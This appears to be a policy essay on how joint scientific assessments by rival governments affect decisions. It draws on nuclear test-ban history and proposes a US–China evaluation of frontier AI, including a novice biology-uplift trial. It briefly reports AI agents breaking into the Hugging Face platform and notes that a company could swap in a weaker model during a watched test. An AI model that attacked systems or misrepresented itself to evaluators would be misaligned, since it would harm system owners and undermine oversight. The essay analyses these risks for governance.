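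One view of how officials use information is that they weigh the costs and benefits of each option and want a clear answer to a clear question, so the quality of the final report matters most. Another view is that officials are short of time and settle for a decision that is good enough. In that case, scientists influence them mainly through repeated contact, during which both sides work out what the problem is. The seismologists' twenty years of meetings and trials fit the second view, while the private study of Iran's missiles was closer to the first.

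The researchers drew their explanations from their cases rather than testing explanations they already had, so the pattern they found may not hold elsewhere. It is also hard to apply to weapons. Clark and colleagues note that many scholars of international relations expect governments to suspect that information from other governments is meant to manipulate them. A defence ministry has more reason for that suspicion than a fisheries ministry, which may also have it.

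### When more research prolongs the argument

Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, doubts that a better report would help in a heated dispute. He argues that nature is so complicated that even honest, careful research gives every side sound facts that suit it. Different disciplines also tend to support different values. What people call uncertainty is often a conflict between well-supported ways of looking at a problem, so more research can add to it.

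His main illustration is the 2000 US presidential election, which depended on the vote count in Florida. The count was a simple fact, but it was hard to establish because the final margin was 537 votes and the machines had rejected more than 175,000 ballots. A newspaper's unofficial recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on the rules for accepting a ballot. Experts on statistics, machines and human perception could have argued about those rules for years. The US Supreme Court ended the dispute 36 days after the election, and most people accepted the result.

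The example shows how a count can involve an unstated value judgement, but it does not help rival governments much. Americans accepted the result because they accepted the court's authority, whereas no court could have told the Soviet Union and the United States how many inspections were enough. Sarewitz recommends first settling disputes over values by political means, which assumes that such means exist.

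Sarewitz also draws on climate science. The official estimate of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled stayed at 1.5–4.5°C for more than two decades, although computer models improved enormously. Another method gave a range of 1.0–9.3°C. Sarewitz concludes that involving more institutions and methods increases uncertainty. That was a fair reading in 2004, but in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed its likely range to 2.5–4°C, which shows that disagreement can last for decades without being permanent.

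The test-ban dispute followed a similar course. New data from American nuclear tests in 1958 widened the disagreement, as Sarewitz would predict. Further research answered most of the scientific question within about ten years, but too late to affect the 1963 treaty.

Sarewitz himself discusses the most obvious exception, the 1987 agreement among governments to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which came after scientists had identified the danger. He replies that the science was unusually simple because one group of chemicals was mainly responsible, that diplomats were ready to act before scientists had answered the main questions, and that the manufacturer DuPont had invented substitutes. This is a good answer, but it narrows his claim, since science can help when action is affordable.

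Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"*, object that Sarewitz contradicts himself. Sarewitz shows that facts and values are mixed together, then asks scientists to stay quiet while politicians settle the values, as if the two could be separated. Lövbrand and Öberg would prefer scientists to be open about the assumptions behind their advice. Their objection is sound in principle, but a rough separation is often possible in practice. For example, the experts of 1958 stated what their network would miss, though they could not say whether missing it was acceptable.

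David Collingridge and Colin Reeve argued in *Science Speaks to Power* (1986) that science seldom guides policy. When people agree on a policy, they accept research that supports it without much scrutiny, and when they disagree, each side attacks the other's research so hard that no finding can settle the matter. Sarewitz cites their work for a related point, that people tolerate claims of certainty more easily when little is at stake. The argument fits the seismic talks of 1959 well, but it fits the 1958 talks less well because the Soviet scientists eventually accepted Western data on explosions in the air.

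Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999) treats disputes over treaty monitoring as political rather than technical. On this view, how much checking people demand depends on what they expect from the rival and from the treaty, so better instruments alone will not end the disputes. The US Senate's 1999 debate on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty supports this, since some opponents would have voted no however well seismologists could detect tests. The main objection is that instruments still affect which agreements are possible. For example, the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty covered only the tests that each side could monitor without inspectors.

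### Thirteen cases and seven conditions

These theories suggest seven conditions that might help a finding take effect. The table gives a judgment of each case as it stood when the study reported. "Cheap to act on" refers to the burden of doing what the finding implied, because signing a report often imposes none. "Follow-up" means that a body or an agreed procedure was ready to take up the result. The last column gives the clearest effect of the findings themselves.

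| Case | Dispute turned on facts | New data could decide it | Both sides set the question | Those who must act took part | Cheap to act on | Result came before a decision | Follow-up existed | Clearest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy scientists, 1946 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Cited; guided the Commission's own studies |
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Changed a decision: test-ban talks opened |
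| Technical Working Group 2, 1959 | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Few agreed findings |
| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–96 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shaped a lasting institution |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Probably shaped the 1990 protocol |
| Fuel cycle evaluation, 1977–80 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Cited in Washington for a change of policy |
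| Biological verification study, 1992–93 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Probably helped to open negotiations |
| US–South Korean fuel study, 2011–21 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Received |
| US–Russian study of Iran, 2009 | Partly | Partly | No | No | Unclear | Yes | No | Received at a high level |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Changed researchers' plans |
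| AI research reviews, 2024–26 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Cited |
| Joint AI tests, 2024–25 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No | No | Changed the testers' own methods |
| Government tests of companies' models, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Companies changed safeguards |

Many of these entries are debatable. The meaning of "both sides" is unclear for mirror bacteria, because some of the authors had themselves wanted to build one. The downside of acting on the Iran study is also unclear, because cancelling the missile sites saved money and pleased Russia but upset Poland and the Czech Republic.

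### Which conditions separate the cases

In six of the thirteen cases, the findings changed, or probably changed, what someone outside the study did: the 1958 conference, the Group of Scientific Experts, the Joint Verification Experiment, the biological verification study, the warning about mirror bacteria and the tests of companies' models. The other seven had weaker effects.

The parties that had to act on the findings took part in all six of the more effective studies and in four of the seven others, so participation seems to be necessary, or nearly so, but not sufficient. The study of Iran lacked it. Its authors briefed powerful people, but no government's own experts had helped to write the report, so no government had to explain why it rejected their work.

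The size of the sacrifice needed to act separates the two groups better. It was clearly small in three cases, all of them among the effective six. It was clearly large in five, and only the mirror bacteria case among these had a strong effect. The researchers in that case gave up something they had wanted, so a large sacrifice does not always prevent action. They had done the analysis themselves and had no rival who would gain if they stopped, unlike a government that admits foreign inspectors.

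Whether the dispute was about facts separates effective assessments from ineffective ones about equally well. The three assessments that clearly addressed factual disputes were all effective, and the two that clearly did not, the 1946 report and the South Korean fuel study, were ineffective. This condition is hard to distinguish from whether governments had little to lose by acting, because the two often occur together. A government with a great deal to lose will usually find objections that have little to do with the data. Two cases partly separate the conditions. The mirror bacteria question was factual, but acting on it meant giving up a lot. Acting on the 1988 experiment required giving up little, although the experiment settled only part of the factual dispute. Both had effects, so either condition may help without the other.

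The remaining conditions explain less. Agreement on the question is about as common among ineffective studies as effective ones. Rival governments can agree on a question because it is vague, as they did in 1946, or because it lets them postpone a quarrel, as the United States and South Korea did. Whether new data could settle the matter is also a poor guide to which studies were effective, partly because the joint AI tests collected plenty of data that nobody needed for a decision.

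Timing, like participation, seems necessary but not sufficient. No effective study clearly reported too late, but several ineffective ones reported in time. The link between follow-up and effect is less consistent. No body was waiting for the 1958 report, yet diplomats were negotiating within ten weeks, whereas the 1959 working group reported to an existing conference and achieved little. A follow-up body probably matters more for how long an effect lasts. The seismologists' design survived because a treaty organisation took it over, but nobody is yet responsible for ensuring that laboratories follow the biologists' advice.

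### Did governments already want the policy?

Governments may simply accept findings when they already want the policy those findings support, and ignore them when they do not. This explanation fits many of the cases and would make most of the table unnecessary. Before the 1988 experiment, the American and Soviet governments already wanted to ratify their treaty. President Obama had doubts about the missile sites in Europe before he could have read the study of Iran, and Ronald Reagan would probably have relaxed Carter's nuclear policy even without the fuel cycle evaluation. AI companies also presumably wanted to fix security flaws in their products.

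The idea that governments accept only convenient findings explains the events of January 1959 less well. Eisenhower had offered to negotiate on the basis of the 1958 report, so it would have been convenient for his administration to play down new data that undermined it. Instead, his own diplomats presented the data. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had opposed a ban from the start and had every reason to welcome it. People within a government want different things, and a finding can strengthen some of them against others.

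Similarly, after the fuel cycle evaluation, Carter's officials cited its findings to argue for concessions on reprocessing that contradicted his 1977 policy. Gerard Smith, who made the case for concessions, may already have favoured them, so this is better evidence that a study can give one side in a government new arguments than that it changed anyone's mind.

The assessment of mirror bacteria is the hardest case for this explanation, because some of the researchers who wrote it gave up work they had wanted to do. But governments may behave differently from researchers.

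Political motives explain little about the details of a policy. Governments wanted a test-ban treaty by 1994 for political reasons, but the seismologists' trials explain why its monitoring system has one data centre rather than four and why it divides seismic stations into primary and auxiliary ones. Haas reaches a similar conclusion from Ikenberry's study and earlier research. He finds that experts influence the form of a policy, while the distribution of power strongly limits how far states follow the experts' preferences. The cases here mostly support this conclusion. What governments already want usually determines whether they act, and a good study can determine the details of the policy they adopt.

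If the only evidence that a government wanted a policy is that it accepted the finding, the explanation is circular and no case could count against it. Avoiding this requires a record of what the government wanted before the finding, such as Carter's 1977 directive or the positions the American and Soviet delegates set out in June 1946. For the South Korean fuel study and the AI companies, much of that record is still private.

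### The difficulty of proving influence

Nobody can observe what a government would have done without a study, but the comparisons in Haas's journal issue are one way to estimate it. If officials' views change soon after experts become active, and do not change in similar countries without such experts, the experts are a likely cause. Most of the cases here do not allow such a comparison because the governments that mattered all took part, as both superpowers did in the Geneva talks.

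Another approach is to look for traces in documents. Citations are easy to count, but they measure attention rather than influence. A citation count would rank the international reviews of AI research above the government tests that led OpenAI to fix ChatGPT Agent, although the tests have the clearer effect. Matching wording, such as that shared by the American decision paper of 1980 and the fuel cycle evaluation, is better evidence, but it does not prove that the writers would have chosen differently without the study. Two documents can also share a phrase because the same person worked on both. This may explain "evidence dilemma", since Yoshua Bengio leads both the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel on AI.

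A study can also affect policy simply by existing. Japan delayed a plutonium plant while the fuel cycle evaluation was under way, and the United States and South Korea put off an argument by starting ten years of research. These effects would have been much the same if the experts had reached the opposite conclusions, so they are not evidence that governments act on scientific findings. The table therefore leaves them out, which makes both fuel studies look less important than they were.

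Thirteen cases are too few to support firm conclusions about seven conditions, which could combine in 128 ways even if each were only present or absent. For both cost and factual disputes, all three "yes" marks fall among the six effective cases. If three marks were placed at random among the thirteen cases, this would happen about 7 per cent of the time. With seven independent conditions, each with the same 7 per cent chance, at least one would show such a pattern by luck about 40 per cent of the time.

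The result also depends on which cases count as effective. Governments might well have ratified the 1974 treaty without the 1988 experiment, or opened the biological weapons negotiations without the experts' study. If both cases move to the less effective group, the four remaining effective cases include all three clearly factual disputes but only two of the three low-cost cases. Whether a dispute was factual would then seem to matter more than cost.

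The thirteen cases are not fully independent. Four belong to the long argument over nuclear testing, two concern reprocessing and three concern AI, so there are only about seven separate disputes. They are also cases that people remember, so assessments that quietly stopped a bad idea are probably missing. The set also lacks a comparison group of similar disputes in which governments commissioned no study.

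Much of the history comes from people who took part or from those who interviewed them. Jacobson and Stein, on whom accounts of the 1958 and 1959 talks rely heavily, interviewed President Eisenhower, his science advisers, most of the American scientists and some British and United Nations officials, but they list no Soviet participants. They gave no citations for material from the interviews, so readers cannot tell which judgements came from people with a reputation to defend. Herbert Scoville, Frode Ringdal and Graham Pearson also wrote about work they had taken part in. Their accounts may be accurate, but participants tend to think that their work mattered. The same applies to AI companies that report how well they responded to government tests.

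## How an international evaluation of frontier AI could be designed

Many published plans for governing AI internationally draw on nuclear history. Most go well beyond evaluation and would have governments inspect companies, ration computer chips or hand dangerous work to an international agency. Earlier joint studies suggest that rivals should start smaller, with a narrow question, a procedure that both sides accept beforehand, and testers on each side who can run it themselves. Even a narrow question can require a large study. Researchers might need more than 600 volunteers to find out whether AI doubles a novice's chance of completing a difficult biology task.

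### Plans borrowed from nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. The best-known proposal is an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have argued that AI's global effects will be large enough to require a regulator on that scale, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also pointed to the Agency as a guide.

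Other writers draw on different parts of nuclear history. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control, arguing that new technologies may need remedies as drastic as those proposed in 1946. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Member countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and together keep essential inputs such as advanced chips from non-members. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) adapt nuclear deterrence, expecting that a government would hesitate to race for dominance if its rivals could sabotage its AI infrastructure.

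All these plans depend on someone being able to measure how capable a model is. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines which technical work rivals could safely do together. Its 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio. One precedent it cites is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Another dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries wanted to avoid an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

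Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals could best cooperate on shared protocols and on methods for verifying what AI developers do. They are more cautious about tests of whether AI helps with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because such tests can expose information that governments keep secret. These tests are among those governments care about most. A shared protocol partly avoids this problem, since countries can agree on how to run a test and then each run it at home.

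### The case against the nuclear analogy

A bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, and governments can control who gets them. AI has no equivalent ingredient. Anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, and companies often have commercial reasons to spread their models widely. An outside commentary published in AI Frontiers gives this as the central objection to an "IAEA for AI". It describes the nuclear non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get without them.

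The usual reply is that advanced chips could play the role of uranium, because a handful of companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States dominate their design and manufacture. The essay answers that smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of restricted chips to China, that Chinese companies may eventually make their own, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. The American government still thinks the controls are worth having, and in November 2026 it tightened them again, including for overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was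 probably many years behind. Chip controls may therefore delay China's progress, but they also give it a reason to stop depending on foreign chips.

AI is also useful across the whole economy, while nuclear technology matters politically mainly as a weapon. A country's first bomb changes its standing immediately, but AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. The essay recommends learning instead from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for technology that many countries already have. Hatz lists other critics' objections: private companies do much of the development, outsiders struggle to detect software, the technology changes quickly, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

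Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. For example, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They infer that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. This inference does not depend on an AI model resembling a bomb. Hatz also says the analogy makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss, but this is a weaker defence because a respectable proposal can still be unworkable.

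The objections are stronger against controlling AI than against evaluating it. Seismologists could measure a nuclear explosion without controlling any uranium. But two of the objections also apply to evaluations. Companies own the models, so a government usually cannot offer a rival access to one without a company's cooperation. Models also change, so results go out of date, whereas the physics of a one-kiloton explosion was the same in 1996 as in 1958.

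Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because bacteria multiply much as software can be copied. Inspectors can miss an undeclared laboratory. An international evaluation would likewise cover only the models made available to it, so it could not show that a country had no others.

### Eight design choices

The table sets out one design that the earlier cases support. Each precedent supports only the design choice beside it, and some precedents come from studies that failed for other reasons.

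| Choice | Suggested design | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The question | One capability, under stated conditions | From 1976 the seismologists specified a monitoring network and left the case for a test ban to diplomats |
| Who sets it | The rival governments together, with advice from developers | American and Soviet officials agreed on the procedure for the 1988 nuclear measurements |
| Who tests | Each side runs the whole test | Each country operated its own stations in the worldwide seismic trials |
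| Access to models | The same version for both sides, starting with models that anyone can download | Government institutes used open-weight models in their first joint exercise |
| Dangerous details | Harmless substitutes, with sensitive findings kept out of the public report | Trial inspections of drug and vaccine plants protected commercial secrets |
| Dissent | Joint text on the measurements, separate national statements on their meaning | The seismologists put national findings in appendices |
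| Renewal | A fixed expiry date, with earlier retesting after a major release | The International AI Safety Report added updates because a yearly edition was too slow |
| The decision | A named decision, with the result that would change it | Companies repaired specific flaws that government testers had found |

The seismologists kept their consensus partly by not addressing how much risk was acceptable, while the experts of 1958 had to choose a threshold that Washington had not set. Governments could publish their own thresholds before the test, so that acceptable risk is settled and the testers only have to measure.

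The hardest choice for rival countries is how much access to give testers. Starting with open-weight models would let American and Chinese testers work on identical files without entering each other's laboratories. Each team could test one American and one Chinese model and then compare transcripts and scores. The most capable models are often private, so the teams would learn little about the greatest dangers, but they would learn whether they could get the same results when neither had a secret to protect. If they could not, negotiating access to private models would be of little use.

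A company could run an agreed test of a private model on its own computers while foreign testers watched. The testers would see the answers without taking the model away, but they would have to trust that the company was running the model it claimed to be. The company could swap in a weaker version, much as Western experts in 1958 feared that someone at a seismic station could switch a few wires. Bucknall and colleagues favour research on verification, which could address this problem.

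Tests that involve people are difficult to repeat often. Testers could run cheap computer tests every few months and use occasional laboratory trials to check what the scores mean. Governments did something similar after 1988, when they exchanged the yields of nuclear tests, which helped seismologists calibrate their remote estimates of yield.

### A worked example from biology

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tried to measure something close to misuse uplift. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.

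The volunteers worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus, three of the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a modified adeno-associated virus, a kind common in gene therapy, instead of a dangerous one. They gave the volunteers goals but no instructions. The scorers did not know which group had produced each sample.

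| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | One-sided P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all volunteers | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. For all three tasks together, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

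The rest of the evidence suggests a modest benefit. The volunteers with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. AI was least useful for assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

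Results from computer-based tests were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The two studies don't contradict each other because they measured different things, and someone who answers a question correctly can still contaminate the cells. If governments agreed to measure "uplift in biology" without specifying which kind, each could cite the study that supported its position.

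Neither result is an upper limit on how much AI can help a novice now. Developers have released stronger models since the laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong's team warned against treating their findings as a worst case.

### How many people a better trial would need

The laboratory trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to succeed, but only 6.6 per cent of the internet group did. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12 per cent.

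Suppose that governments want to know whether AI doubles the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. With rates of 0.066 and 0.132, the top of the fraction is about 1.38 and the bottom is 0.00436, which gives 317. A slightly more exact formula gives 320, so the trial would need about 640 people, more than four times as many as took part in 2025. At 39 four-hour sessions each, they would spend about 100,000 hours in the laboratory.

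The organisers could save money by choosing an easier task, because detecting a rise from 30 to 60 per cent, also a doubling, takes only about 42 people in each group. But an easier task is less like the one that worries governments. The organisers could also count how many steps each person completed, which uses more of the data, but they would then have to agree on how dangerous it is to get halfway.

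### What rivals would have to settle beforehand

The results of the 2025 trial were open to dispute. A developer could point out that the AI group did slightly worse on the main measure. A worried government could reply that AI significantly improved cell culture among people who attended regularly, though that improvement falls just short of statistical significance if dropouts are counted as failures. Soviet and American seismologists had a similar dispute in 1959 over which readings to exclude.

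Rivals would therefore need to fix the main outcome and the treatment of dropouts before anyone entered the laboratory. They would also have to agree on who counts as a novice, which models and safeguards to test, what the comparison group may use, and whether the statistical test is one-sided or two-sided. Hong's team used a one-sided test because they tested only whether AI helps. To detect a doubling, a trial needs about 250 people in each group with a one-sided test, rather than 320 with a two-sided test.

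The governments would also need a procedure for changing the study's rules. The organisers of the 2025 trial relaxed one requirement on the second day because too few people were passing the first task. After the trial ended, but before learning which group had done better, they lowered the target for virus production. That is reasonable in an academic study, but in a joint study by rival governments, both sides would have to agree to each change.

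The way Hong's team assigned volunteers to groups could be especially useful to rivals. At times registered in advance, an independent statistician took random numbers from a public source run by NIST, the American standards agency, so outsiders could check that nobody had rigged the assignment. A Chinese team might not trust an American source, but the two governments could each provide a source and combine the numbers.

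Most importantly, governments would need to agree on how they would respond to each possible result. For example, they could require stronger safeguards if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates lay above 1, and leave the rules unchanged if the whole interval lay below 2. If 21 of 320 people succeeded in each group, the interval would run from about 0.56 to 1.79, which excludes a doubling. The 2025 interval reached 2.62 and would have met neither condition, so governments would also need to agree on what to do in that case, such as recruiting more people. An interval from 1.1 to 1.8 would meet both conditions, so they would have to decide which one took priority.

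Statistics cannot determine whether a doubling is the right threshold. A government that fears a pandemic above all might want to act on a much smaller increase. A side that dislikes the result could also argue that newer models have made it obsolete. The organisers could limit this by agreeing what improvement on computer tests would trigger a new trial, and by letting the old result stand until then.

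### Openings in Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was to meet by November. The two governments also promised a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reproduces their statements, which are almost identical, but the Chinese version calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording, according to *US-China AI hotline?* (Mint). The difference in names does little harm by itself, but a similar difference over what counts as an incident would be more serious. The seismologists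 had this kind of problem in 1959, when their English and Russian texts did not match.

The dialogue looked as though it might cover testing when Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main AI agreement Bessent described afterwards was that both leaders thought humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the written statements released after the talks did not include this agreement. Trump also said that at least minimal safeguards would be good, but when reporters asked what he meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according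 to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, although the new American chip restrictions were only days old, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

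The incident channel may be a better starting point for technical work than the dialogue. Paul Triolo, an adviser on China and technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff. One likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as agents built with OpenAI's models did in 2026 when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Staff classifying such cases together would need common terms for what an agent did and how much help it had. Testers need the same terms, and the two governments could develop them without exchanging models. The channel would cover only incidents that had already happened, so it could not replace tests before release.

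### Evaluators inside the companies

An international evaluation could also build on American developers' agreement to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These embedded evaluators can watch a model change during training and read internal records, which would reduce delays and give them more access. But they depend on the company's invitation, and the specialists who signed the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions in September want to keep that dependence from affecting the results.

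Embedded evaluators would do less to reassure a rival country. China has little reason to trust an American evaluator invited by an American company, and the United States would be just as doubtful of a Chinese evaluator invited by a Chinese company. American officials are also unlikely to let a Chinese evaluator read a leading company's internal records. Another essay from AI Frontiers, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, proposes that both countries give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. This would provide much stronger assurance than a voluntary invitation, but governments would have to consent to inspections, which they have often refused to do. In the meantime, evaluators in the two countries could use the same protocol and publish their scores in the same format.

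Pacing AI development would also require such evaluations. If governments or companies agreed to slow down when models reached a dangerous level, someone would have to determine when models had reached it and when safeguards had improved enough to continue. Political support for binding limits is uneven. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari urged Congress to pause advanced AI development, while Trump promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. A shared test could be useful to both sides because it does not commit anyone to a pause, but for the same reason, agreeing to one would be weak evidence that a government was willing to slow down.

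### Leaks, delay and a weak standard

Working with a rival can make the rival stronger. Bucknall and colleagues note that some safety techniques also make models more useful. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, can make it both safer and more capable. Joint tests of dangerous abilities could reveal what a government knows about weapons, and a hostile partner could hide a backdoor in jointly built software. Testers could reduce these risks by using harmless tasks and letting each side inspect the shared code. *Elicitation*, the work of getting a model's best performance, would still be a problem. A thorough test depends on it, but a tester who explains the method in enough detail for a rival to check it also teaches the rival how to use the model.

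A government could also use an evaluation to put off a decision, as the United States and South Korea did with their study of pyroprocessing. A laboratory trial with 640 people would give a reluctant government a legitimate reason to wait a year or more. The organisers could set a deadline and agree on interim safeguards that would stay in force if the testers missed it. That would encourage developers to help finish the trial, though anyone who preferred the interim safeguards might try to slow it down.

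The third worry is that a joint test would give a weak standard credibility. Governments that must all approve a test may settle for one their own companies are sure to pass, and the companies could then advertise the result as proof of safety. A reader who saw only that 5.2 per cent of novices in the 2025 trial succeeded with AI and 6.6 per cent without it might well conclude the models were harmless. Testers could make that mistake less likely by printing the largest effect their data did not exclude beside every reassuring result. In the 2025 trial, that effect was a 2.6-fold increase in success.
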